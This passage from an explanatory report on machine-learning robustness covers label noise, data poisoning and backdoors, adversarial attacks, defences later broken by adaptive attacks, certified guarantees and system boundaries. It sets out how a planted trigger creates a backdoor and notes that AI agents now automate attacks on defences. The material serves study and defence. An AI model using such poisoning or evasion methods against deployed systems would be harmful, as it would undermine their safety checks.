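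These models are now old, but newer ones show the same gap between artificial and natural tests. *GRAPE-Bench* (2026) tested current models with multiple-choice questions about degraded videos. Gemma beat Cosmos by 3.4 to 7.0 points under synthetic degradation but trailed it by 5.2 to 7.4 points on real degraded footage, so a buyer relying on the synthetic test would have chosen the worse model for real footage. Larger models did better, up to a point. In the Qwen 3.5 family, accuracy on real footage rose from 65.7% for the smallest model to 82.2% for one about thirty times larger. But Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), scored 85.4%, only 2.2 points more than a model with less than a twentieth as many.

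Hardening a model against one kind of change can make it less robust to another. In *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026) audited 22 models that process images and text. Versions of CLIP hardened against small pixel changes did worse than ordinary CLIP on unaltered but difficult photographs, and on images of objects with misleading words stuck to them. SigLIP2, a newer family of models, did best overall. Jia and colleagues suggest that its training data may be the reason, but they did not test this.

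Synthetic tests are more useful for deciding which images to test physically. In *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took images that 44 classifiers had labelled correctly and ranked them by how much confidence in the right answer remained after digital corruption. They then compared this ranking with the classifiers' errors on photographs of the same images, shown on a screen or printed on paper. Under mild conditions, the 20% of images ranked riskiest contained 67% of the failures on screen and 45% of those on paper. When images were ranked by the model's confidence on the clean version instead, the figures were 58% and 36%. Under the most extreme print conditions, the corruption-based ranking was hardly better than chance. These results are compatible with those of Taori and colleagues, who asked which models are robust rather than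 which images a given model will get wrong.

Some gaps in training data cannot be filled in advance, such as photographs of a road sign that will be introduced next year. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) measured how language models cope with text from a different period than their training text. Their performance fell steadily as the gap in time grew. The loss was greater on text newer than the training text than on older text, and every deployed model has to handle newer text. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey, reports that a language model's performance can also fall abruptly when the input switches to another language or to highly specialised jargon.

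### Errors in labels and measurements

Statisticians were worried about bad data long before machine learning. Take ninety-nine readings of 10 and one of 1,000. Their mean is

(99 × 10 + 1,000) / 100 = 19.9,

which is nearly twice what almost every reading shows. Their median, the middle value when the readings stand in order of size, is 10. If the bad reading were a million, the mean would be 10,009.9 and the median would still be 10.

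Robust statistics studies estimates that, like the median, move by at most a limited amount when some readings are bad. For example, the numbers from 1 to 99 have a median of 50, and adding ten enormous values moves it only to 55. The median tolerates bad readings as long as they make up less than half of the data. Once they are the majority, no one can tell from the numbers alone which group is right.

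The same idea applies to training because ordinary training minimises the average loss. If a model had to summarise the hundred readings with a single number, minimising the squared errors would give the mean, and minimising the absolute errors would give the median. The choice of loss therefore affects how far one extreme example can shift the model. Some methods go further and ignore the examples with the highest loss, assuming that wrong labels are hard to fit. But rare examples are also hard to fit. If only twenty photographs in a training set show signs in fog, these methods may discard them as errors, which creates a gap in coverage.

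The harm from wrong labels depends on their pattern. Suppose a training set has 43 kinds of sign, and 30% of the stop signs carry a wrong label picked at random from the other 42. Each of those 42 labels then appears on about 0.7% of the stop signs, while the correct label appears on 70%. A learner that picks the most common label for each kind of image will therefore label all the stop signs correctly. With unlimited data, the correct label remains the most common until the share of wrong labels reaches 42/43 (about 98%), or 50% if all the wrong labels are the same. A large network with a finite training set can memorise individual wrong labels, so it will do worse.

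People who label training data rarely make random mistakes. They are much more likely to confuse a distant 30 speed limit sign with a distant 80 sign than with a stop sign. One remedy is to have three people label each photograph and use the majority label. If each person is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others, the majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time. But if the photograph is blurred, all three see the same blur, so their errors are not independent. A majority vote also can't correct errors caused by faulty instructions, or by faulty software when a program assigns the labels, as one does for some network traffic datasets.

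Measurement errors affect the inputs x instead of the labels y. A sensor may drift, add noise, miss readings or stick at its last value. Outlier filters are of little use against some of these faults. For example, a stuck sensor still reports plausible values. Taking the median does not correct a constant error either, such as a thermometer that always reads three degrees too high.

Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting*, simulated eight sensor faults on data about air quality, a wind turbine, an electricity transformer and motorway traffic. They corrupted the readings given to already trained forecasting models, so by this report's division the test belongs mainly to the algorithmic layer. Some of the models that did best on clean data degraded sharply under these faults, so choosing a model by its clean-data error is risky. The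 researchers also tried a remedy at the data layer, training models on seven related faults that did not appear in the test. This worked best on the traffic data, where missing and stuck readings did the most damage. Where distorted values did the most damage, disturbing the training inputs randomly or adversarially worked better.

### How poisoning works

Deliberate changes to training data can do more harm than accidental errors because an attacker can choose the most damaging ones. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks ranging from flipped labels that make a model worse in general to backdoors that leave its ordinary accuracy intact. Other attacks make a model give the wrong output for one particular input, without the trigger that a backdoor needs.

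These attacks all exploit the fact that training moves a model towards whatever lowers its average loss, regardless of who supplied the examples. Flipped labels move the model's boundary between two kinds of sign to the wrong place, so it confuses them more often. An attacker plants a backdoor by creating a false association. Suppose that 200 of 40,000 training photographs show various signs with a small yellow square on them, and all 200 are labelled as speed limits. In this training set the square predicts the label perfectly, so the model can lower its loss by relying on the square whenever it is present. When the square is absent, the model classifies signs as usual. A backdoor works like a shortcut, such as the notes on X-ray images that Freiesleben and Grote describe, except that an attacker deliberately put it in the data.

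Real triggers can be much harder to notice than a yellow square. Li, Zhao and colleagues mention visual patterns that people cannot see and, for text models, particular words or a writing style.

### Why a clean test set can miss a backdoor

Flipped labels that reduce a model's general accuracy will lower its score on any untampered test set, but a backdoor may not. Suppose the recogniser with the yellow-square backdoor names 97% of ordinary signs correctly and misreads every sign that has the square. On a test set of 5,000 photographs without squares, it scores 97%, the same as an equally accurate recogniser with no backdoor. In terms of the definition of robustness, the trigger is the modifier, and this test set never varies it. A larger test set without squares would measure accuracy on ordinary signs more precisely but still would not reveal the backdoor.

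A test set drawn from the poisoned collection would not reveal the backdoor either, just as it would not reveal the contractor's mislabelled end-of-speed-limit signs. About 0.5% of its images will have both the square and the attacker's label, so the backdoor slightly improves the recogniser's score.

A test with yellow squares would expose the problem, but the tester would have to guess the trigger, and there are too many possible colours, shapes and positions to try. Some methods instead search the finished model for signs of a trigger. According to Li, Zhao and colleagues, these defences need access to the model's internals and a small set of data known to be clean.

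### Filtering and provenance

One defence is to remove poisoned examples before training. Filters flag examples that stand out, for instance because they differ from others with the same label. They work less well when the attacker makes the examples look ordinary. Because poisoned examples are rare, even a good filter can remove more clean data than poisoned data. If a filter catches 90% of the 200 poisoned photographs and wrongly flags 2% of the other 39,800, it removes 180 poisoned photographs and 796 clean ones, so over four fifths of what it removes is clean. The clean photographs it removes are also likely to be unusual ones, which the model needs to handle unusual conditions. The 20 poisoned photographs that remain may still be enough for the backdoor to work.

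Provenance checks trace where the data came from. The developers can record who supplied each photograph, so that they can remove everything from a supplier who turns out to be dishonest. They can also store a digital fingerprint of each file that reveals any later change, which protects the data between collection and training. However, a fingerprint cannot reveal whether a photograph was already poisoned when the fingerprint was recorded.

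Provenance is also hard to establish for data from the web, which comes from a huge number of sources, most of them unknown to the developers. Checking the data by hand instead is unrealistic. Mayilvahanan and colleagues had almost 200 million images after removing duplicates. At one second per image, a person working day and night would need more than six years to look at them all.

### A guarantee from voting

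Testing a defence against known attacks leaves open whether it will withstand new ones. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) gives this as a reason to look for provable defences, since attackers may develop stronger attacks that adapt to the defence. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, proved a guarantee of this kind with a method that is quite simple:

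1. Divide the training set into separate parts, say 100, so that every example is in exactly one part.
2. Train one model on each part.
3. Give a new input to all 100 models and return the label with the most votes.

Suppose that 70 models label a sign as a stop sign and 30 label it as a speed limit. If an attacker inserts or deletes one training example, only one part changes, so at most one model changes its vote. The worst change for the defender is a vote that moves from "stop" to "speed limit", which cuts the lead of 40 by two. After 19 such changes the vote is 51 to 49, and the answer is still "stop". After 20 it is 50 to 50, and the outcome depends on the rule for ties. More generally, m changes cannot alter the result if

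n₁ − n₂ > 2m,

where n₁ is the number of votes for the winner and n₂ the number for the runner-up. Here 40 > 38, so no 19 inserted or deleted examples can change the result, whatever they contain.

Altering an example may count as two changes. In Levine and Feizi's main method, an example's content determines which part of the training data it belongs to, so an altered photograph may move from one part to another and change the votes of two models. The 70 to 30 vote therefore protects against only 9 altered photographs, compared with 19 if each stays in its original part. For attackers who change labels but not images, Levine and Feizi keep each example in its original part by sorting the examples by image alone.

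The proof requires that the rule assigning an example to a part not depend on the other examples. If the developers cut a list into 100 equal pieces, one insertion near the top could push examples across every later boundary and affect nearly all the models. The proof also requires training to be repeatable, with the same data always producing the same model. Otherwise votes could change by chance, and nobody could attribute a change to the attacker's examples.

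The method reduces accuracy because each model sees only a fraction of the data. Levine and Feizi tested it on a German collection of 39,209 training photographs showing 43 kinds of road sign. The last column of the table gives the largest attack for which at least half of the test images were still both correctly labelled and covered by the guarantee.

| What the attacker may do | Parts | Accuracy without an attack | Size of attack covered |
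|---|---|---|---|
| Insert or delete examples | 50 | 89.2% | 20 |
| Insert or delete examples | 100 | 55.9% | 4 |
| Change labels only | 50 | 97.1% | 25 |
| Change labels only | 400 | 95.8% | 176 |

Splitting the training data into more parts gives more votes, so the lead can be larger, but it makes each model weaker. With 100 parts, each model has on average about nine photographs of each kind of sign, and the models disagree so often that the guarantee shrinks. The results are much better when only the labels have been changed, because the images can still be trusted. Every model can then use features learned from all of the images and needs only the labels from its own part.

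*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) suggests that cleverer voting may bring little improvement. If its conjecture is true, voting defences are already within a constant factor of the best possible guarantee, provided that their models learn from as few examples as any method could. Progress would then have to come mainly from models that need less data.

*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains that the guarantee extends to backdoors only if the trigger does not work on models trained on clean data. Suppose a stop sign with a yellow square gets 70 votes for "stop" and 30 for "speed limit", and the attacker inserted no more than 19 photographs. The clean training set would have given the same answer, because the guarantee covers removing up to 19 photographs as well as adding them. But if the square is so large that it hides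 the sign, even models trained on clean data will misread it, and voting will not help.

The guarantee also holds only if the number of poisoned examples is within a limit, which the developers can't verify by counting votes. The survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) notes that defences based on majority votes assume this number is small compared with the dataset. Twenty photographs are about 0.05% of the German collection. A dishonest supplier who contributed 1% of the collection would control about 390 photographs, far more than the guarantee covers.

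A large majority of the models can still be wrong. Levine and Feizi's guarantee covers whether an attacker can change the result, not whether the result is correct. The contractor's error, for example, would be in all 100 parts, and so would the gap if nobody photographed signs in snow. In either case, all 100 models could vote for the wrong label, and a unanimous vote has the strongest guarantee.

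## Robustness of the learning algorithm and the trained model

Levine and Feizi's voting method limits how much a few training examples can affect an answer. It does not protect against changes to the image being classified, so an attacker who alters the image of a sign may fool all 100 models at once. Researchers use the word "robust" for resistance to both kinds of change, although they are separate problems.

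### Stable training and stable outputs

A learning procedure has algorithmic stability if it produces similar models when something about the training run changes slightly. The change might be one photograph swapped for another, a different setting, or a different seed, which is the number that determines the random choices made during training. For swapped examples, a common definition requires that

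|L(A(S), z) − L(A(S′), z)| ≤ β

for every labelled image z and every pair of training sets S and S′ that differ in one example. A(S) is the model that the procedure A produces from S, L is the loss, and β is the most that one example can matter.

A small β keeps a model from doing much better on its training data than on new data of the same kind. A training photograph differs from a new one only in that the model has learned from it. Swapping one for the other in the training set changes the loss by at most β, so the expected gap between training loss and loss on new photographs is also at most β.

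However, a stable procedure can produce a fragile model. A procedure that ignores its data and always returns the same network has β = 0, but that network might change its answer when a few pixels change. An unstable procedure can also produce robust models. For example, a procedure could toss a coin to choose between a model that labels every image a stop sign and one that labels every image a speed limit sign. Altering an image never changes either model's answer, but rerunning the procedure with a new seed can change the answer for every image.

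Stability matters to a manufacturer that retrains its recogniser every month, because two versions that are both 97% accurate can disagree on up to 6% of signs if they make their errors on different ones. Changing the random seed varies only the learning procedure, not the training data or the input, so it fits best in the algorithmic layer.

### How small changes add up

To test whether a model withstands altered images, a tester first has to decide which alterations count. The perturbation set of an image x contains every altered version under consideration, usually

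Δ(x) = {x′ : ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε},

where ‖x′ − x‖ is the size of the change and ε is the attacker's budget. There are several ways to measure size:

- ℓ∞ is the largest change to any single number in the image.
- ℓ2 is the ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.
- ℓ0 is the number of pixels that change, by however much.

In the four-part definition of robustness, the alteration is the modifier, Δ(x) is the domain, the model's label is the target, and the tolerance is zero.

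Which changes to an image are allowed depends on the distance measure. Images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, have 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values in total. The usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lets each value change by up to about 3% of its range. If every value changes by the full 8/255, the ℓ2 distance is (8/255) × √3,072 ≈ 1.74, far more than the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5. Changing a single value by half its range stays within the ℓ2 budget but exceeds the ℓ∞ budget.

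A linear model shows why changes this small can matter. It multiplies each feature of the image by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ.

Say a positive score means "stop" and a negative one "speed limit", and there are 1,000 features, each with a weight of 0.01 or −0.01. An attacker who can change each feature by 0.05 lowers the features with positive weights and raises those with negative weights. Each change lowers the score by only 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005, but together they lower it by

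1,000 × 0.0005 = 0.5.

Suppose a linear model classifies a sign as a stop sign if its score is positive and as a speed limit sign if its score is negative. An attacker who can change each feature by at most ε can shift the score by up to ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|), where wᵢ is the weight of feature i. A shift of 0.5 is enough to lower a stop sign's score from 0.4 to −0.1, which makes the model misclassify it as a speed limit sign. The largest possible shift grows with the number of features, even if ε stays the same.

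Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If each feature moves up or down by 0.05 at random, the typical shift in the score is √1,000 × 0.0005 ≈ 0.016, about a thirtieth of the shift the attacker achieves. A model can therefore do very well in tests with random noise and still be easy to attack. Neural networks are nonlinear, but they are often close to linear within a small region around an image. There, the gradient, which gives the effect of a tiny change in each input on the loss, takes the place of the weights.

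### Adversarial training

Ordinary training looks for the model with the lowest average loss on the training images. Robust training looks for the model with the lowest average loss after an attacker has altered each image in the most damaging way allowed:

minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) of [ the maximum over x′ in Δ(x) of L(f_θ(x′), y) ].

Here θ stands for the model's adjustable numbers, f_θ is the model and y is the correct label. This is called a min-max objective, and its maximum is over altered versions of each photograph. Worst-group training also has a min-max objective, but takes the maximum over groups of photographs.

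For the linear model, the inner maximum has an exact answer, because the worst alteration always moves the score by ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|) in the wrong direction. For a large neural network, finding the exact maximum is generally impractical, so developers approximate it with an attack. The usual choice is projected gradient descent, which Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, describe in detail. With the settings used in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, adversarial training on a photograph of a stop sign goes like this:

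1. Start from a random point in the photograph's perturbation set.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every colour value.
3. Move each colour value by 2/255 in the direction that raises the loss.
4. If a value is now more than 8/255 from where it was in the original photograph, move it back to that limit.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there have been ten moves.
6. Adjust the model to lower its loss on the altered photograph, with the label still "stop sign".
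7. Go on to the next photographs and attack the adjusted model.

Each adjustment needs ten gradient computations for the attack and one for the model, so training takes roughly eleven times as much computing as usual.

If the attack in steps 2 to 5 is weak, the model learns to withstand only weak attacks. Tramèr and colleagues examined defences that combined a new idea with adversarial training, and found that many were less robust than adversarial training alone.

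Some difficulties would remain even with a perfect attack. In ordinary learning, if a family of models is not too flexible, picking the member with the lowest training error works well given enough data. *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (Montasser, 2023) shows that this method can fail when the goal is robustness. Such families can still be learned robustly, but sometimes only by a procedure that may return a model from outside the family, such as a majority vote among several of its members.

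### Where image benchmarks stand

Researchers measure progress by robust accuracy, which is ideally the share of test images that a model labels correctly under every perturbation in the perturbation set. In practice, they measure the model's accuracy under a particular attack, as *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) explains.

RobustBench, the best-known leaderboard for image classifiers, uses AutoAttack, a fixed combination of four attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed the 186 adversarially trained models listed on RobustBench, the newest from 2024. The most robust CIFAR-10 model labelled 93.6% of unaltered images correctly and 75.28% under attack with perturbations of up to 8/255. A well-known model from 2019 scores 59.53% under attack, about 16 points lower. The average for all 98 CIFAR-10 models attacked with the same perturbation limit was 53.44%.

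These scores apply only to the kind of change being tested. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) let an attacker change 20 of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image by any amount. Two models from RobustBench, one trained against ℓ∞ changes and the other against ℓ2 changes, were only 7.4% and 6.2% accurate under this attack. A model trained against changes to a few pixels was 31.9% accurate, though under some other attacks in the comparison its accuracy had appeared to be above 75%.

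### Defences that later attacks broke

A successful attack proves that a model fails on an image, but an unsuccessful attack does not prove that the model is robust there, because a better attack might succeed. Measured robust accuracy can therefore be higher than the true figure, but not lower. *A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning* (Huang, 2026) separates whether a failure exists near an image from whether a given method can reach it.

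Many published defences made failures harder to find without removing them. For example, one defence rounds every colour value to one of a few levels before classifying the image. A tiny change usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero and the attacker can't use it to decide how to change the image. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls this a shattered gradient. Slightly larger changes, still within the size limit set for the attacker, may cross a rounding threshold and fool the model. Other defences transform the image at random, so the gradient differs each time, or pass it through so many repeated computations that the gradient vanishes or explodes.

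Attackers can work around such obstacles. They can leave out the rounding when they compute the gradient but include it when they check the result. If the defence is random, they can average the gradient over many draws. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) used such techniques to get past seven of the nine defences accepted at a leading machine learning conference that year.

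Researchers responded by testing their defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed for one particular defence. By 2020 nearly all new defences came with such a test. Tramèr and colleagues then took thirteen of them from leading conferences and broke them all with existing techniques, in most cases reducing accuracy under attack to that of an undefended model. In many cases the original researchers had reused an attack built for an earlier defence, or had used an attack that maximised a quantity that could be high without the model making an error. The developers of all but one defence agreed that the new attack worked, and the remaining developers did not reply.

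Some defences add a dummy class for each real one, such as a second "stop" label that a car treats exactly like the first. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026) points out that standard attacks are designed to make any other label score higher than the true one. The dummy is the easiest label to raise, so the attack ends there while the car still reads the sign as "stop", and the defence looks much stronger than it is. A proper test has to push the image away from both labels.

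Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, count over thirty published defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective. They sort most defences into three approaches: training on adversarial examples, using a separate model to detect and reject them, and cleaning the input before classification. AI agents have begun to automate adaptive attacks, which Tramèr and colleagues thought nobody could do. In the conference version of *AutoAdvExBench*, from mid-2025, agents together broke 37% of the defences implemented in real research code, and current models are far more capable.

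*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) names adversarial training and randomised smoothing as two defences that have held up under adaptive attack. Adversarial training scales poorly to large models, and its protection does not carry over to other kinds of input change. Randomised smoothing comes with a proof of robustness. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, consider even robustness to small, bounded changes "largely unsolved". They call it a toy problem because withstanding such changes is necessary for security but far from sufficient.

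### Certification by randomised smoothing

A certificate guarantees that no change within a stated limit alters the answer, including changes that no one has tried. Randomised smoothing provides one by classifying many noisy copies of an image and returning the most common label. The noise is drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, independently for each colour value. If the winning label has probability p, above one half, then no change with an ℓ2 size below

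R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

can alter the answer. Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a normally distributed quantity falls with probability p. For σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99 it is about 2.33, so

R = 0.25 × 2.33 ≈ 0.58.

The formula comes from working out how quickly the winning label could lose its lead. Adding a change of size r to the image shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by r. The lead shrinks fastest when a flat boundary separates the copies labelled "stop" from the rest and the shift points straight at it. At p = 0.99, the centre of the cloud lies 2.33 standard deviations from that boundary. One standard deviation is 0.25, so a shift of 0.58 moves the centre to the boundary, where "stop" has a probability of exactly one half.

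Nobody knows p exactly, so the developers estimate a lower limit by sampling, and this limits the radius they can prove. Suppose they accept a 1 in 1,000 chance of overestimating p. If 1,000 noisy copies all get the same label, they can claim that p is at least 0.993, which gives a radius of 0.62. With 100,000 copies, all in agreement, the radius is only 0.95. Labelling that many copies takes a lot of computing for one image, and a car needs an answer many times a second.

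A radius of 0.58 is also quite small. Spread evenly over the 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 image, it allows each colour value to change by less than 3 on a scale of 0 to 255. In a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, the change is less than 0.5. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* notes that certified radii are typically smaller than changes people cannot see. More noise gives a larger radius for the same p, but makes the images harder to recognise, which lowers p and accuracy.

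Like the guarantee from voting, this one can hold for a wrong prediction. It covers only the smoothed classifier, not the original network, and only ℓ2 changes within the certified radius. Fog or a sticker usually changes an image by far more. The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) describes the Shadow Attack on certified defences, which makes changes that look slight to people but exceed the certified radius, so it does not contradict the guarantee. The altered image can then receive a certificate for its wrong label.

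### Worst-case and probabilistic robustness

A single failure anywhere in the perturbation set is enough to make a model non-robust in the worst-case sense. Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, recommends asking instead how common the failures are:

PR(x, γ) = the probability that f(x′) = f(x),

where x′ is a random alteration of x within distance γ, drawn from a stated distribution.

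Worst-case and probabilistic robustness can disagree completely. An attacker can flip the linear model's score of 0.4 by moving each of the 1,000 features by 0.05. If each feature instead moves up or down by 0.05 at random, flipping the score would require a shift of about 25 standard deviations, which has a probability below 1 in 10¹⁰⁰. The model fails the worst-case test, but its probabilistic robustness is effectively 100%.

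Zhao links worst-case robustness to security and probabilistic robustness to safety. If no one is trying to cause an error, the risk of failure only has to stay below an acceptable level. Probabilistic robustness is also easier to estimate. If a tester tries 10,000 random alterations of an image and finds no failure, the failure rate for that image is below 0.03% with 95% confidence. The same test provides almost no assurance against an attacker, who needs only one failure and does not choose alterations at random.

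The result depends on the distribution, which is harder to choose well than it looks. Much of the work Zhao surveys uses random noise, but mud on a lens darkens a patch of neighbouring pixels together. A tester who adds independent noise to each pixel will practically never produce that pattern, even with many samples. Averaging over many images can also hide how failures are distributed. A recogniser with an average probabilistic robustness of 99% may fail on 1% of the alterations of every sign, or on every alteration of one sign in a hundred. Zhao therefore lists measures that focus on the worst cases, such as the average over the worst few per cent.

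Methods designed to improve probabilistic robustness have so far done little for worst-case robustness. Zhao suggests a version of adversarial training that could improve both. Ordinary adversarial training looks for the alteration with the highest loss. The proposed version would look for the alteration at the centre of the largest region of failures, since correcting the model there should remove the most failures. No efficient algorithm for this exists yet.

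Randomised smoothing gives a worst-case guarantee that no alteration within the radius changes its answers. It is easy to mistake for a probabilistic method because it uses random noise to compute those answers.

### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Robust models are usually less accurate on unaltered images. The best CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's analysis makes 6.4 errors per hundred unaltered images, whereas the best ordinary model makes 0.5. That comparison exaggerates the cost of robustness, because the ordinary model also has a different design. Bunzel therefore compared each robust model with an ordinary model of the same or a similar design as well:

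| Images and budget | Average accuracy of robust models, unaltered images | Average accuracy under attack | Average loss against a similar ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 of 0.5 | 91.79% | 76.36% | 3.50 points |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ of 8/255 | 87.49% | 53.44% | 7.59 points |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ of 8/255 | 66.61% | 32.12% | 17.47 points |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ of 4/255 | 73.12% | 46.69% | 8.52 points |

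About half of the matches are approximate. With exact matches only, the average losses range from 4.0 to 14.0 points. Only two robust models did better than their match, both by 0.4 points or less.

Researchers disagree about whether this loss is unavoidable. One view is that it comes from the data. Suppose a recogniser can use 1,000 weak features, each averaging 0.05 for stop signs and −0.05 for speed limit signs, with random variation of 0.5. A single weak feature is nearly useless, but the average of all 1,000 varies by only 0.016 and gives the right answer 99.9% of the time. The recogniser can also use one strong feature, the outline of the sign, which is right 90% of the time and which the attacker cannot change. An attacker who can shift every weak feature by 0.1 can make a stop sign's weak features look exactly like a speed limit sign's. A model that has to withstand this attack does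 best to rely on the outline, so its accuracy on unaltered signs falls from 99.9% to 90%, whatever the training method. This fits the explanation of adversarial examples that Freiesleben and Grote consider dominant, since the weak features are useful but fragile patterns.

Yang and colleagues argue, by contrast, that a classifier can be both accurate and robust. In the image collections they studied, photographs from different categories differ by much more than an attacker is allowed to change an image. They conclude that such a classifier must exist for these collections, and that accuracy is lost because training methods fail to find it.

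The two views are partly compatible. A perfect classifier may exist but need far more data than anyone has, and until that much data is available, a robust model would have to do without the fragile patterns. Bunzel's averages would be much the same under either view. However, the gap has narrowed over the years, so at least part of the early loss was avoidable.

### Hornischer's theorem

Yang and colleagues' argument depends on a gap between categories. In *Synthese*, a philosophy journal, Hornischer (2025), in *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*, proves what happens without one. The simplest version of the theorem has three premises:

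1. The realistic inputs form a connected space. Anyone could turn one realistic image into any other by gradual changes, with every image along the way also realistic.
2. Two inputs count as similar if the distance between them is less than ε, and ε is the same everywhere.
3. Trustworthy behaviour is robust. If the model shows a trustworthy behaviour on some input, it also shows it on every similar input.

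A behaviour here is anything an observer can check about the model's output, such as labelling an image as a stop sign. Therefore, only trivial behaviours, which the model shows on every input or on none, are trustworthy.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that labelling images as stop signs is trustworthy, and that the model labels image A as a stop sign but not image B. By the first premise, a path of realistic images leads from A to B. If the path is 50 units long and ε is 0.1, dividing it into 1,000 steps of 0.05 makes each image similar to the next. The model labels A as a stop sign, so by the third premise it labels the second image as one too. Repeating this reasoning for all 1,000 steps shows that the model must label B as a stop sign, which contradicts the assumption. Hornischer compares this to an argument by the philosopher Timothy Williamson about someone who feels cold at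 dawn and hot at noon, and whose feelings change imperceptibly from one moment to the next.

The proof does not depend on how the developers trained the model, so the result also applies to a recogniser that never makes a mistake. Any recogniser that labels some images as stop signs and others not must switch somewhere along the path, and the images on either side of the switch are similar. The theorem still allows high robust accuracy, because a benchmark measures how many test images have a safe neighbourhood, while the third premise requires one for every realistic image that gets the label.

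The first premise is plausible for road signs, even though nobody manufactures a sign halfway between a stop sign and a speed limit sign. Fog could thicken in front of a stop sign until the image is blank, then clear to reveal a speed limit sign, and every image in that sequence would be realistic.

Hornischer's main theorem does not need the first premise, or any particular measure of distance. It uses four principles instead:

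- Factivity: if the model shows a behaviour robustly, it shows that behaviour.
- Robustness: every trustworthy behaviour is robust.
- Countermodels: if the model sometimes fails to show a trustworthy behaviour, there is an input on which it robustly fails to show it.
- Moore-closure: if a behaviour is trustworthy, it is also trustworthy that the model cannot be tricked into it by a similar input.

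Suppose that all four hold, and that on some input the model does not say "stop" but would do so on a similar input. It can then be tricked into saying "stop". By Moore-closure, not being open to this trick is a trustworthy behaviour, and here the model fails to show it. By Countermodels, there is then an input on which the model is robustly open to the trick. On that input and all similar ones, it does not say "stop". But being open to the trick means that it does say "stop" on some similar input, which is a contradiction. So if all four hold, a trustworthy behaviour can have no boundary. The argument adapts Fitch's paradox, a result in the theory of knowledge that if every truth can be known, every truth is already known.

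Hornischer considers several responses to this result. One is to accept it, which does no harm if the inputs fall into separate clusters, with all stop signs, for example, more than ε away from everything else. The model can then behave uniformly within each cluster. Yang and colleagues describe this situation, but many tasks have no such gaps.

Another option is to let the safe distance vary from input to input. An image 0.001 from the boundary would then need to be safe only against changes smaller than 0.001. This avoids triviality by giving up Countermodels, but the resulting definition is too weak. A typical neural network computes a continuous score, and if it labels an image "stop" whenever the score is above 0.9, every image with that label has some safe distance, however tiny. Every such network would count as robust regardless of its training. Requiring a minimum distance would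 rule this out but bring back the original problem.

Hornischer finds a probabilistic definition more promising. It requires the behaviour to occur on most similar inputs, for instance with a probability above 70%, with closer inputs counting for more. The chain argument no longer works, since the next image along the path may be one of the exceptions. The four principles still lead to triviality, even with a weaker form of Factivity, so one of them must be rejected. Hornischer gives a two-state example in which Countermodels fails and the other principles hold.

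It is less clear that this helps with images. Where the boundary is roughly flat, about half of the inputs around a borderline image lie on the other side, so that image misses the 70% threshold. A recogniser could decline to answer in borderline cases. The theorem would still apply, because there would be a boundary between "stop" and no answer, but the recogniser could keep "stop" and "speed limit" more than ε apart, so that no change of ε or less turns one into the other.

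## Robustness of the whole deployed system

A recogniser that gives no answer in borderline cases helps only if something else in the car, such as a map or the driver, can take over. System robustness concerns how all these parts work together. Bayram and Ahmed would count the system's ability to recover from hardware failures and software bugs as resilience.

### Where the system ends

Testers first have to decide what belongs to the system. The candidates are:

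- sensors, such as the camera
- preprocessing, which turns sensor readings into the model's inputs (flow exporters, which summarise network traffic, do this in intrusion detection)
- the model
- decision rules, which turn the model's output into an action or restrict what an AI agent may do
- the hardware that runs all this
- outside services, such as an online map
- operators, such as the driver or staff who review uncertain cases

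Whether a system counts as robust can depend on which components are assessed together. Suppose the cable to a car's camera comes loose. The model that labels the images is undamaged, but the camera and model together fail because they produce no labels. The car as a whole is robust to this fault if it detects the missing images, slows down and hands control to the driver.

An outage at Cloudflare, a company that relays and protects web traffic, shows how much this matters in practice. Cloudflare uses a machine learning model to score each request for signs that it comes from a bot, an automated program. On 18 November 2025 a faulty file disrupted the proxies, the programs that relay the traffic and run this model. According to the account that Cloudflare (2025) published that day, the effects varied widely:

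| What the boundary encloses | What happened |
|---|---|
| The model that scores requests | Cloudflare reported no fault in it |
| The newer proxy, including the model | It returned errors instead of web pages |
| The older proxy, including the model | It relayed traffic but scored every request zero |
| A website behind the older proxy that ignored the scores | It worked normally |
| A website behind the older proxy that blocked suspected bots | It probably turned away many real visitors |

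A robustness claim should therefore state what counts as part of the system, as well as how much variation the system can tolerate. A manufacturer that counts the driver as part of the system can make a weak recogniser look acceptable, but only by assuming that the driver is paying attention.

### Failures around a sound model

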